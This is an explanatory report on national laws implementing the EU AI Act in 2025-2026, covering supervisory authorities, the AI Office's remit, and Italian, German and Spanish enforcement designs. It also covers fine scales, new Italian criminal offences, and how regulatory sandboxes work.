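# National laws implementing the EU AI Act, 2025 to 2026

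## What the AI Act requires of each member state

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those in uses or products the Act lists, such as hiring software or medical devices. Providers of some other systems, including chatbots, must tell people that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces a separate set of rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT. The 27 member states do most of the remaining work, and each needs its own laws or decrees to do it.

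### Why a regulation still needs national law

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so a company in Lisbon or Tallinn owes the duties in it whether or not its national parliament has acted. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the latest amendment to the Act, closes with the standard formula for regulations, "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". A directive, the other main form of EU legislation, sets a result and leaves each state to write a law that achieves it, so companies mostly deal with the national statute.

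Enforcing the regulation, however, also requires national law. The EU can order a state to have a supervisory authority, but the state decides which of its agencies gets the job. That agency then needs a basis in national law before it can enter an office, order a product off the market or fine anyone, and the company it fines needs a procedure for defending itself. In June 2025, Roberto Viola, head of the European Commission department responsible for digital policy, wrote to the member states about these gaps in a letter titled *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*. He asked each government which legal act designates its authorities and which provisions of national law give them the powers in the EU's 2019 regulation on product checks, which the AI Act extends to AI systems. Until a state has such provisions, the Act binds companies there, but it may be unclear who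 can act against them.

### The duties and their dates

When the Act came into force, Kai Zenner, a policy adviser in the European Parliament, counted 88 tasks for the national level and classed 55 of them as day-to-day enforcement (Zenner 2024, *The AI Act*). A state has far fewer duties that it must meet by legislating or by naming someone.

The earliest duty fell due on 2 November 2024. Under Article 77, each state had to identify the public bodies that protect fundamental rights under EU law, such as equality bodies, publish the list, and send it to the Commission and the other states. Being listed gives a body access to information, but its supervisory powers have to come from national legislation, as the Austrian government's guidance, Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, explains. Under the original wording, which the European Commission's *Article 77* still displays, a body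 could request documentation about the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. It had only to inform the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems on the market or in use, orders corrections and takes enforcement action. Since July 2026, under an EU amendment, the request goes to that authority, which must obtain the material from the company where necessary. The amendment also removed the restriction to Annex III. The rights bodies keep any powers other laws give them to question companies directly, but under the AI Act they now depend on the market surveillance authority, and if their state has not appointed one, they have nowhere to send their requests. By June 2026 all 27 states had named their Article 77 bodies, but the tracking website artificialintelligenceact.eu (2026) rated only nine as clear on the authorities that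 the next duty concerns.

Articles 28 and 70 require each state to have at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which the Act together calls national competent authorities. As Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, the notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that assess AI systems before they reach the market, but does not assess the systems itself. Article 28 requires it to avoid conflicts of interest with those organisations, and the staff who assess an applicant cannot also decide whether to approve it. A state may hand the assessment of applicants to its national accreditation body. The 2026 amendment, generally known as the AI Omnibus, lets those organisations, if they also work under EU product law, make one application for both approvals where that law provides for it. The notifying authority under the product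 law handles the application unless the state designates another.

One market surveillance authority in each state must also serve as the single point of contact. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, describes this role in *Single Point of Contact* as the central address for the AI Office and the authorities of other states. The AI Office is the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models and some AI systems.

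The deadline for all of this was 2 August 2025. Article 70 sets that date for publishing the authorities' contact details and for a first report on their resources. The duty to designate has no date of its own, as Zenner noted. It took effect on the same day because the original text of Article 113, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, applied the provisions on notifying authorities, governance and penalties from then.

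*Article 70*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, also requires the authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". They must have adequate money, technical means and infrastructure, and enough permanently available staff who between them understand AI technologies, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law. The state must review these needs every year, but the article sets no numerical minimums. Instead, Article 70(6) requires each government to report on its authorities' finances and staff, and to judge for itself whether they are adequate, by 2 August 2025 and every two years after that. The Commission passes the reports to the European AI Board, where each state has one representative, for discussion and possible recommendations.

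Article 99 required states to lay down rules on penalties and notify the Commission of them by the same August date. The Act sets the maximum fines, which reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices. Each state must make fining possible under its own law, and may add warnings and other non-monetary measures. Viola's letter allowed for delay in both the penalty rules and the designations. A government without an adopted law was to report the steps it had taken, the steps remaining and the date it expected to finish.

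Article 57 requires each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with other states. A sandbox is a supervised scheme in which firms develop and test AI systems with a regulator's guidance before release. The sandboxes were originally due to be operating by 2 August 2026.

Beyond these obligations, the Act leaves some choices to national parliaments. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only where national law permits it, and within the limits in Article 5. A state that passes such a law must notify the Commission within 30 days. States may also give workers more protection against their employers' use of AI than the Act does. Since July 2026 they can authorise real-world tests of high-risk AI in products such as cars and aircraft, if they first adopt and notify a framework for the tests.

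### Cases that go to existing regulators

Article 74 limits each member state's choice of market surveillance authorities under Article 70 by setting a default for several kinds of high-risk system.

| High-risk systems | Default authority | What the state may do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | The regulator that already supervises the product | Choose another relevant authority in appropriate circumstances, with coordination between the two |
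| Systems that regulated financial institutions sell or use in direct connection with financial services | The financial supervisor | Choose another relevant authority in appropriate circumstances, with coordination |
| Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and democratic processes | The data protection authority | Choose only an authority that meets the independence conditions of the EU's police data directive |

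The first two rows have a practical basis, since a medical device regulator already knows the manufacturers and their files. In the letter, Viola asked any state that departed from them to justify its choice and explain how the authorities would coordinate. The third row is stricter. Article 70 requires an authority to use its powers independently, whereas the police data directive protects the institution itself from outside influence, so a unit inside an interior ministry would not qualify. Market surveillance must also not interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity.

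Under *Article 74*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, providers of high-risk systems must give the market surveillance authority full access to documentation and to the data sets they used for training, validation and testing, as far as it needs them for its tasks. To get source code, the authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

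The AI Omnibus took machinery out of the first row of the table by moving it to Section B of Annex I, where only a few of the AI Act's provisions apply directly. It also instructed the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### The line between national authorities and the AI Office

The Commission has always had sole charge of general-purpose AI models. The AI Omnibus also moved responsibility for some AI systems from member states to the Commission's AI Office. *Article 75*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, now gives the Office sole authority over two groups of systems. The first is systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. The second is systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine designated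 by the Commission under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

The first group has exceptions, which stay with the states:

- AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I
- critical infrastructure
- systems that law enforcement bodies, border authorities and financial institutions provide, so far as Article 74(6) covers them
- the administration of justice

Whether the AI Office or a national authority is responsible depends on the company as well as the software. If a developer builds a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office supervises the developer. An unrelated employer that uses the chatbot to sort job applications remains under its national authority, because the AI Office has exclusive competence over a deployer (the organisation using a system) only if the deployer is also the provider or part of the same group. If a separate software firm builds a recruitment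 tool on the developer's model, national authorities normally supervise both the tool and the firm.

A national authority with well-founded suspicions about a system under the AI Office's control can still send the AI Office a reasoned request asking it to act, through its state's single point of contact. The AI Office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why. If a national authority cannot complete an investigation of a high-risk system because it cannot get information about the underlying model, the AI Office has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant.

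The Commission also depends on national authorities. When a company obstructs an AI Office inspection, the national authority has to help, with the police if necessary. The AI Office can also ask a national authority to carry out an inspection on its behalf, and that authority's officials then work under their own national law. A state that has not legislated can therefore weaken enforcement even in cases that formally belong to the Commission. Before the amendment passed, Marcelin reported for the European Parliament's research service that researchers saw enforcement under the Act as still predominantly decentralised and thought this could make it uneven. The new Article 75 reduces that problem mainly for the biggest providers and platforms.

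### What the AI Omnibus postponed

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the governments, on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

The start date of the rules for high-risk AI has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Member states also have another year to set up their AI sandboxes, which must be in operation by 2 August 2027.

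The postponement was partly due to the states' own lateness. The recitals of the European Union's amendment, which set out its grounds, cite the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities" alongside missing technical standards. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems appeared only in October 2026.

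The Omnibus left the other deadlines on the list unchanged. States had to name authorities, report on their resources and adopt penalty rules by 2 August 2025, so a state without a market surveillance authority in December 2026 is sixteen months late.

### What national authorities have had to enforce since August 2026

The enforcement powers of national market surveillance authorities began to apply on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026). The rules these authorities must currently enforce are a fairly small part of the Act. Eight prohibitions had applied to companies since February 2025, including those on manipulative AI, social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. A ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December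 2026.

The transparency duties in Article 50 began on 2 August. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), they cover AI that interacts directly with people, AI that generates synthetic content, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and deepfakes or AI-written text on matters of public interest. Providers of generators on the market before that day had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output. The Omnibus softened the AI literacy duty in Article 4. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

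Article 74's default authorities for products, finance and policing apply only to high-risk systems. The Act leaves each state to decide which authority enforces the bans and the transparency duties.

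## Which authorities the national laws put in charge

Cyprus gave all the work under the Act to one existing body, Finland and Ireland divided it among the regulators that already supervise each sector, and Poland plans a new authority. Most other states have chosen or proposed a version of one of these three designs. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that runs the artificialintelligenceact.eu tracker, described each state's arrangements as of 17 June 2026.

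In Cyprus, the Commissioner of Communications is the market surveillance authority, the notifying authority and the single point of contact. Finland's Law 1377/2025, in force since 1 January 2026, divided AI duties among existing regulators, including the Energy Authority and the Medicines Agency. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, is Finland's single point of contact. Ireland's Statutory Instrument 366 of 2025 named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities. The enterprise minister is Ireland's single point of contact until a National AI Office takes over, which was planned for 2 August 2026.

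The Netherlands and France also prefer existing regulators. Under a Dutch draft of April 2026, ten sectoral authorities would both supervise the market and approve certifiers. The data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate would coordinate them. France's bill would give the coordinating role to the directorate for competition and consumer affairs. Both texts were still proposals in mid-June 2026. Poland's bill, which would create a Commission on Development and Safety of AI, was further along. The lower house adopted it on 11 June, and it then went to the upper house.

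These designs are more alike than they appear, because Article 74 steers product, finance and policing cases towards existing regulators. A "central" authority in a large state therefore mostly gets the remaining cases, such as hiring and education. Italy, Germany and Spain have each divided cases between central and existing authorities differently.

### Italy: two government agencies

Italy was the first member state to pass a national law implementing the AI Act. The Senate approved the government's bill on 20 March 2025 and the Chamber of Deputies amended it on 25 June, according to the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The resulting Law 132/2025 took effect on 10 October.

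Article 20 of Italy's AI law makes the national cybersecurity agency, ACN, the market surveillance authority and single point of contact. AgID, the agency that digitises public administration, is the notifying authority. On financial markets, they work with the central bank, the securities regulator CONSOB and the insurance regulator IVASS, as the Ordine degli Avvocati di Sondrio's *In G.U. la nuova legge italiana sull'intelligenza artificiale* summarises. The law left the government to detail the agencies' powers, and the government's draft decree devotes 33 articles to them.

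The government had already chosen ACN and AgID in its original bill, which *L'applicazione dell'AI Act in Italia e la tutela del consumatore* (Rabitti and Bassan, 2025) analyses. Both agencies belong to the executive, and critics objected to this from the start. In March 2024 the data protection authority (Garante Privacy, 2024) argued that Article 70's requirement of independence and impartiality follows directly from the "constitutional" dimension of the EU's AI rules. The Garante is itself an independent authority, so it had a stake in the outcome. The digital rights group Hermes Center (2024) called for a single new independent authority. Opposition senators proposed the same in their bill of 25 September 2024, *Istituzione dell'Autorità nazionale per l'intelligenza artificiale e le neurotecnologie* (Basso, Boccia and colleagues, 2024). Deputati PD, the Democratic Party's group in the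 Chamber, held that a government agency should not manage AI, whoever is prime minister.

The Commission also raised this point in a detailed opinion on the bill, which it sent to Italy in early November 2024. According to the Hermes Center (2025), the Commission told Italy to meet the independence standard of the EU's police data directive. Agrati (2025) adds that the Commission made several criticisms and warned of possible infringement proceedings if the final text ignored them. Italy's parliament kept both agencies.

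AgID has responded to these concerns by emphasizing cooperation. In CINI's *AI Act quali prospettive per l'Italia*, an account of a discussion on the Act, a speaker named Pucciarelli said AgID had worked well with the data protection authority and ACN, and he expected this to continue. Such cooperation partly addresses the concern about fragmented supervision, but not the one about independence, because agencies that cooperate well can still take instructions from the government.

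The objection is strongest for policing, migration, justice and elections, where that directive's stricter conditions apply. In other areas, an agency inside the executive can comply with Article 70 if ministers don't intervene in its cases. Hungary has gone further than Italy by making a minister the market surveillance authority, under Government Decree 344/2025.

### Germany: eighteen months from draft to law

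A German ministry draft was circulating by 13 January 2025, when the news service Tagesspiegel Background reported on it. A general election followed in February, and the new digital ministry published its own draft in September. *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026), a press release issued by the industry association Bitkom on 11 February 2026, says the cabinet adopted the bill that day, although some overviews give 10 February.

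The cabinet's version would give the Länder, Germany's 16 federal states, the new task of supervising the AI that their own public bodies use. On 27 March the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the Länder, responded with 18 points. The Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026) contains these points and the government's replies.

The Bundesrat mainly wanted more centralisation. It asked for the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, to supervise AI in regulated products as well, arguing that parallel structures would waste money and scarce specialists. The government refused. It said that the risk of an AI system inside a machine or a medical device depends on the product, so one regulator should assess both, and that companies should keep the regulator they already know.

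The Bundesrat also proposed letting a Land hand its new task to a federal authority by treaty, and asked for the task to start a year later. The government agreed to examine the treaty proposal but rejected the delay because it had serious doubts that the constitution allows a federal agency to supervise Land bodies, even for twelve months. The final law contains neither change.

The Bundestag's digital committee approved the bill on 10 June. The governing CDU/CSU and SPD voted for it, the AfD and the Greens voted against it, and the Left abstained (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, 2026). The committee added two reviews of the supervisory structure, one within 18 months and one within three years, but left the division of work largely unchanged. The full Bundestag passed the bill on 11 June. *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (Pappelbaum,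 2026) reports that an attempt in the Bundesrat to call in the mediation committee, which negotiates between the two chambers, failed on 10 July. The law (KI-MIG) took effect on 29 July.

### What the KI-MIG gives the Bundesnetzagentur

The published text, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), divides market surveillance as follows.

| AI system or user | Responsible authority |
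|---|---|
| Everything the law does not assign elsewhere, such as a private employer's hiring tool | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, Section A | The federal or Land regulator for that product |
| Systems directly connected with a regulated financial activity | BaFin, the federal financial supervisor, or the firm's other financial supervisor |
| High-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, justice and elections, outside Land bodies | An independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur |
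| Any system that a public body of a Land supplies or uses | The authority that Land law designates |
| Media companies' AI for journalism or advertising | The authority that Land law designates |

In Germany, each regulator enforces the whole AI Act in its field, including the bans and the transparency duties. The Bundesrat had wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to enforce all the bans, so that the Länder would not have to build up the expertise. The government preferred to have companies deal with one authority per sector.

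BaFin supervises a bank's credit-scoring system, while the Bundesnetzagentur supervises the software the same bank uses to select staff. The Bundesrat thought this split would cause constant doubt about who is responsible and asked for BaFin to supervise all of a bank's AI systems. The government answered that most cases are clear and that the change would require BaFin to build expertise far outside finance.

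The Bundesnetzagentur is also Germany's single point of contact and central complaints office. It announced on 29 July that it was taking up both roles with immediate effect (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Existing product authorities approve the certifiers in their own fields, and the federal cybersecurity office (BSI) approves those for biometric systems until Germany names an authority under a separate EU cybersecurity law. The Bundesnetzagentur is not the general notifying authority, although the government called it one in its reply to the Bundesrat.

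A coordination and competence centre at the agency helps the other authorities with difficult cases and works towards uniform answers to common legal questions. It cannot give orders to Land authorities, because the government reads the constitution as forbidding such mixed federal and Land administration. VITAKO (2026), an association of public-sector IT providers, had asked for the centre's interpretations to be binding, since the Länder may otherwise apply the Act differently.

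In Germany, the dispute over independence concerns the chamber, whose three members are the president and vice-presidents of the Bundesnetzagentur. The law bars them from seeking or taking instructions, and staff who work for the chamber answer only to its members. The Bundesrat doubted that this arrangement satisfies the police data directive, warned of an infringement procedure and asked the government to consider involving the data protection authorities. The government replied that it had examined the matter thoroughly and that a fully independent chamber complies with the directive.

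The German guarantee is strong on paper, but the same three people also run an agency whose other AI work is supervised by the digital ministry, so they must refuse instructions in one role and accept them in the other. Under a separate exception for the tax administration, the Bundesnetzagentur needs the finance ministry's agreement before it can use its enforcement powers against a federal tax authority it suspects of breaking the AI Act. If the two do not agree by a deadline the agency sets, the case passes to the finance ministry.

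### Spain: a new agency that shares the work

Spain founded its AI supervisory agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act. AESIA is an autonomous agency of the digital ministry and serves as the single point of contact and a market surveillance authority. However, the law that would complete Spain's supervisory system was still a draft in June 2026.

Spain's cabinet approved its draft law on 11 March 2025. Under the draft, the data protection agency would supervise biometric and border systems, the governing council of the judiciary would supervise AI in the courts, and the central electoral board would supervise systems that affect elections. The central bank, the insurance directorate and the securities regulator would supervise AI in their own markets. Product regulators would remain responsible for the products they already oversee, and the Spanish Agency for the Supervision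 of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) would handle the remaining cases. A directorate-general of the digital ministry would be the notifying authority.

Spain therefore has a specialised agency without a fully centralised system. The draft also avoids part of the Italian dispute because, although AESIA is as close to its ministry as ACN is to the Italian government, it would not oversee AI in the courts or elections.

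### One complaint in three countries

Suppose a company sells video-interview software to employers in Italy, Germany and Finland. A rejected applicant suspects that the software scored her emotions, a practice the AI Act bans in the workplace.

In Italy, a person with a complaint about an employer's AI system would go to ACN. In Germany, they would write to the Bundesnetzagentur, which would handle the case itself if the employer is a private firm, including a bank. If the employer is a city council, the agency would forward the complaint to the authority designated by that Land and tell the person which one. In Finland, they could start with Traficom, the single point of contact, but the regulator that Law 1377/2025 makes responsible for the system would decide the case.

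A complaint that the software ranks applicants badly would take the same routes, but only from 2 December 2027, when the high-risk rules for hiring begin to apply.

### Central or distributed supervision

The case for central supervision is strongest where many public bodies use the same software. The industry association KI Bundesverband (2026) noted that a company selling AI to schools across Germany may have to negotiate with 16 authorities, and doubted that every Land data protection authority could find the staff. The Bundesrat gave the example of tax software, which one Land typically develops and all the others then use, so up to 16 authorities could assess the same program and reach different conclusions. The Bundesrat proposed that one assessment should be valid in every Land, but the KI-MIG contains no such rule.

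The case for leaving supervision with existing sector regulators is stronger for physical products. The safety of an AI system in an insulin pump depends on the pump, so a separate AI authority would have to rely on the medical device regulator or repeat its work. Finance is similar, at least for credit scoring and insurance pricing. The government made this argument in its reply to the Bundesrat, and it is persuasive for those fields. It barely applies to schools or tax offices, where the government relied on constitutional law and conceded that differing assessments could create legal uncertainty.

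The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) puts the annual cost to public administration at about €49 million, of which the Länder and municipalities bear €33 million. These estimates do not settle the matter, because a central authority would still have to pay for much of the same work. The Länder also disputed the figures and called the estimate of €28,000 for their one-off costs unrealistic. The government defended its method, saying that the Länder it had surveyed carry out 76.5% of all market surveillance done by the Länder.

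As a compromise, Germany centralises the cases that don't clearly belong to a sector regulator. This is sensible for private companies but weaker for the public sector, where each of the 16 Länder must find people who can assess the same AI systems.

### Staff and early enforcement

Even the central authority may lack staff. The German bill estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur needs 43 posts for the AI Act, 33.2 for specialist work and 9.8 for support. It estimated that three other federal agencies need 26 between them, half at the cybersecurity office. The bill left the actual posts to later budgets.

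*Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* (Moraht, 2026) reported on 26 August 2026, four weeks after the law took effect, that the government planned no additional posts for the agency's work on digital services and platforms. Moraht called the shortfall against the calculated staffing need huge. The agency also enforces the EU's laws on online platforms and data sharing and will soon take on political advertising, so AI supervision has to compete with this other work for staff.

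*KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, from the privacy law site Dr. Datenschutz, argues that data protection authorities usually matter more than the Bundesnetzagentur to companies that use AI. This is plausible for a hiring tool until December 2027, because data protection law already applies in full to applicants' data. The independent chamber must give the Bundestag its first annual report, covering 2026, by 31 March 2027.

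## Fines and regulatory sandboxes in the national laws

The AI Act sets the maximum fines for the whole EU, but national law determines who imposes them, which procedure applies and whether public bodies have to pay. The Act also describes what happens inside a regulatory sandbox, while each member state provides the authority, the staff and much of the organisation.

### The ceilings in Article 99

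Article 99 sets three levels of fine. Each is either a fixed sum or a share of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher for large firms and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones.

| Breach | Ceiling | Large firm with €2 billion turnover | Small firm with €10 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practices banned by Article 5 | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €700,000 |
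| Main duties for high-risk systems, duties of certifiers, transparency rules | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €300,000 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to an authority or certifier on request | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €100,000 |

Without the rule for small firms, the firm in the last column could owe €35 million for one banned practice, three and a half times its annual turnover.

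For large firms, the percentage gives a higher maximum fine than the fixed sum once turnover exceeds €500 million on the first two levels and €750 million on the third. Below those points the fixed sum is the maximum, and it can be a larger share of turnover than the stated percentage. A large company with a turnover of €200 million can be fined up to €35 million for a banned practice, which is 17.5% of its turnover.

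These are maximums, and the Act doesn't set a scale of fines below them. The authority has to consider, among other things, how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, how many people it harmed, whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, and whether other authorities have already fined it for the same conduct.

Article 99 sets no maximum fine for some breaches, such as failing to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights or refusing to explain a decision to the person it affects. These breaches fall under none of the article's three levels of fines, so states have to set the penalties themselves. The national systems don't cover developers of general-purpose models, because the Commission fines them directly.

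### Who imposes the fine

Article 99 lets courts impose the fines where a country's legal system requires it. Denmark needs this option because Danish law generally treats such fines as criminal penalties. In Finland, the supervisory authorities can impose fines of up to €100,000 themselves, and a separate sanctions board handles larger fines, which make up most of the range in Article 99.

Cullen International (2026), a regulatory research firm, surveyed 19 European countries in April 2026 and found that only Denmark, Finland and Italy had national AI laws in place, while nine more had proposals. Italy's law still lacked its rules on fines.

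### Germany's two sets of fines

Germany uses its general law on regulatory offences for breaches that fall under the three EU levels of fines. The authority hears the company and issues a penalty notice. The company has two weeks to object, and if the authority maintains the notice, the case goes through the public prosecutor to a court.

The KI-MIG, as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, makes three changes to that procedure:

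- It disapplies the general law's own limits on fines, which are far below those in the AI Act.
- It disapplies the provision that ties a company's fine to an offence by one of its managers. An authority should therefore not have to identify a culpable manager before it fines the company.
- It prevents the prosecutor from dropping a case without the consent of the authority that issued the notice.

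The second set of fines, capped at €50,000, covers duties that Article 99 leaves out. It applies to companies that withhold documents or system logs from an authority, skip or mishandle a fundamental rights impact assessment, or fail to explain a decision made with a high-risk system in fields such as hiring, education or credit. Certifiers that fail to report to their notifying authority face the same cap. A bank with €2 billion in turnover could be fined up to €60 million if nobody properly oversees its credit-scoring system, but only up to €50,000 if it refuses to tell a rejected customer what part the system played.

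The €50,000 provisions refer to the AI Act as it stood on 13 June 2024, although the AI Omnibus had amended the Act two days before the KI-MIG took effect. The outdated reference should matter little for now, because most of the duties these provisions cover relate to high-risk systems and do not yet apply. Neither set of fines covers the AI literacy duty in Article 4.

Germany's KI-MIG exempts federal, Land and municipal bodies from both sets of fines, a choice that Article 99 leaves to the member states. If a city council used software that scored job applicants' emotions, the responsible authority could order it to stop but could not fine it. A private employer doing the same would risk the highest level of fine.

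Even before issuing the order, the authority must inform the body that supervises the council and let it comment, unless the matter is urgent or a compelling public interest prevents this. For police and other law enforcement bodies, the authority cannot skip this step even in an emergency. There is a reasonable case for exempting public bodies from fines, since a fine would only move money from one public budget to another. But the exemption leaves German authorities dependent on orders in areas where AI decisions are often hardest for people to avoid, such as benefits, schools and policing.

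Orders can still be costly for companies. Market surveillance authorities can enter business premises, inspect systems remotely through technical interfaces and bring in outside experts. A bank that challenges an order from BaFin must comply with it while the case is pending. The KI-MIG applies the same rule to AI in medical devices and radio equipment. In the Bundesnetzagentur's ordinary cases, a challenge normally suspends the order unless the agency specifically requires immediate compliance. The KI-MIG also extends Germany's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the AI Act, which may help authorities find breaches that outsiders could not detect.

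### Spain's draft scale

Spain's draft law, as the government presented it in March 2025, sorts breaches into minor, serious and very serious. It sets minimum fines as well as maximums:

- Banned practices are very serious and cost between €7.5 million and €35 million, or 2% to 7% of turnover.
- Other very serious breaches, such as failing to report a death caused by an AI system, cost between €7.5 million and €15 million, or 2% to 3%.
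- Serious breaches, such as leaving a deepfake unlabelled, cost between €500,000 and €7.5 million, or 1% to 2%.
- Minor breaches, such as a missing CE mark, cost less than serious ones.

A small firm may again face the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover. With a turnover of €10 million, it would owe between €200,000 and €700,000 for a banned practice, while under the AI Act alone the fine could be anything up to €700,000. The minimum fines make penalties easier to predict but leave the authority less room to be lenient with a first mistake. The draft would also let the authority provisionally withdraw a system from the Spanish market after a serious incident.

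These amounts could still change, because the law was still a draft in June 2026.

### Italy's delegated decrees

Italy's parliament delegated the writing of the rules on fines to the government in Article 24 of Law 132/2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132*, 2025). The government had twelve months from the law's entry into force to write them, and the compliance firm GLACIS gives the deadline as 10 October 2026.

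Italy met that deadline with three days to spare. The cabinet gave the draft preliminary approval on 10 June and sent it to parliament on 3 July. The minister for relations with parliament asked the committees to treat it as urgent, even though the opinions of the data protection authority, ACN and AgID had not yet arrived. The cabinet approved the final version on 4 August. According to Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act*, Legislative Decree 179/2026 is dated 7 October and took effect on 23 October, almost fifteen months after the EU's deadline for penalty rules.

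Italy's decree gives several bodies the power to impose fines. In the version the government sent to parliament, Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), AgID can fine certifiers and the market surveillance authorities can fine everyone else. Those authorities are ACN, the three financial supervisors and, for high-risk systems in policing, migration, justice and elections, the data protection authority. Studio Cataldi confirms that the final decree keeps this role for the data protection authority. This answers much of the objection that Italy's two government agencies, AgID and ACN, lack independence, because it removes the cases with the strictest EU conditions from their control.

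The draft also allows milder sanctions for breaches that cause little harm or danger. Instead of imposing a fine, the authority can order the company to end the breach and not repeat it, and can specify the steps and a deadline. If the breach is already over, the authority can publish a statement naming the company and what it did. A company that ignores an order pays the fine for the original breach, increased by up to a third but still within the maximum.

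Individuals who are themselves subject to the Act, such as self-employed developers, face half the fine a company would. Directors and shareholders pay nothing for their company's breaches. Germany's general procedure has no such reduction specific to AI, although its authorities can consider a person's financial means.

noze's *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026), an analysis by an Italian consultancy, reports that the government aligned the penalties with the AI Omnibus so that Italy would not punish conduct the EU did not yet require. It also describes a consequence of a different kind: a dismissal decided solely by an automated system is void. For an employer this may matter more than a fine, since the worker keeps the job, and the rule applies whether or not the system counts as high-risk. It does not cover software that only screens job applicants.

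Some of the procedural rules may still be missing. The July draft leaves the details of ACN's inspections to a further regulation from the prime minister and its complaints procedure to a decree by ACN's director.

### Deepfakes and other Italian crimes

Law 132/2025 also created a criminal offence that the AI Act does not require. The new Article 612-quater of the criminal code punishes anyone who unjustly harms a person by spreading, without their consent, images, video or audio of them that AI has falsified or altered. The material must be capable of passing as genuine. The penalty is one to five years in prison. Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim, but can act without one if, for instance, the victim is incapacitated or is a public authority targeted because of its functions.

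Article 50 of the AI Act requires organisations and professionals who publish deepfakes to label them, and the ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 concerns systems that produce intimate or child abuse images. Because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, neither rule applies to a private individual who makes a fake recording of a neighbour and circulates it, but the Italian offence covers that person. The offence does not apply to a deepfake that harms nobody, even if Article 50 required the publisher to label it.

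A second decree, Legislative Decree 160/2026, changed the criminal code from 30 September 2026, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). According to noze, the new Article 437-bis punishes people who fail to adopt security measures required for high-risk systems or who unlawfully alter such systems. In the June draft, failing to adopt the measures carried one to five years in prison if it endangered someone's life or safety, and two to eight years if it endangered public safety or state security. The final ranges may differ. The decree also helps people who sue for damages, because courts presume that a breach caused the damage.

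Italy has added prison sentences to the administrative fines and made lawsuits easier, while Germany's KI-MIG contains only fines and orders. Italy's rules are stricter as written, but their effect will depend on whether prosecutors have the expertise to bring cases.

No national authority appears to have published a fine under the AI Act by early December 2026. National enforcement powers began to apply only in August, and most high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. Article 99 requires member states to report fines to the Commission every year, so the first ones should become visible even if an authority does not announce them.

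### How a sandbox works

A sandbox offers a company the chance to settle doubts about the rules with a regulator before it faces a fine. Take a start-up that is building software to rank job applicants. The process under Articles 57 and 58 would run as follows:

1. The start-up applies to the authority that runs the sandbox. It should receive a decision within three months, and as a small firm it normally pays nothing.
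2. The two sides agree a plan, which sets out the aims, conditions, methods and duration of the project.
3. The start-up develops and tests the software under supervision. The authority points out risks, for example that the ranking disadvantages older applicants, and explains how it reads the Act's requirements. It can suspend the project if the start-up cannot reduce a serious risk.
4. The authority provides written proof of what the start-up completed and an exit report on the results. Market surveillance authorities and certifiers must take these into account favourably, but the software still has to pass the usual conformity assessment.

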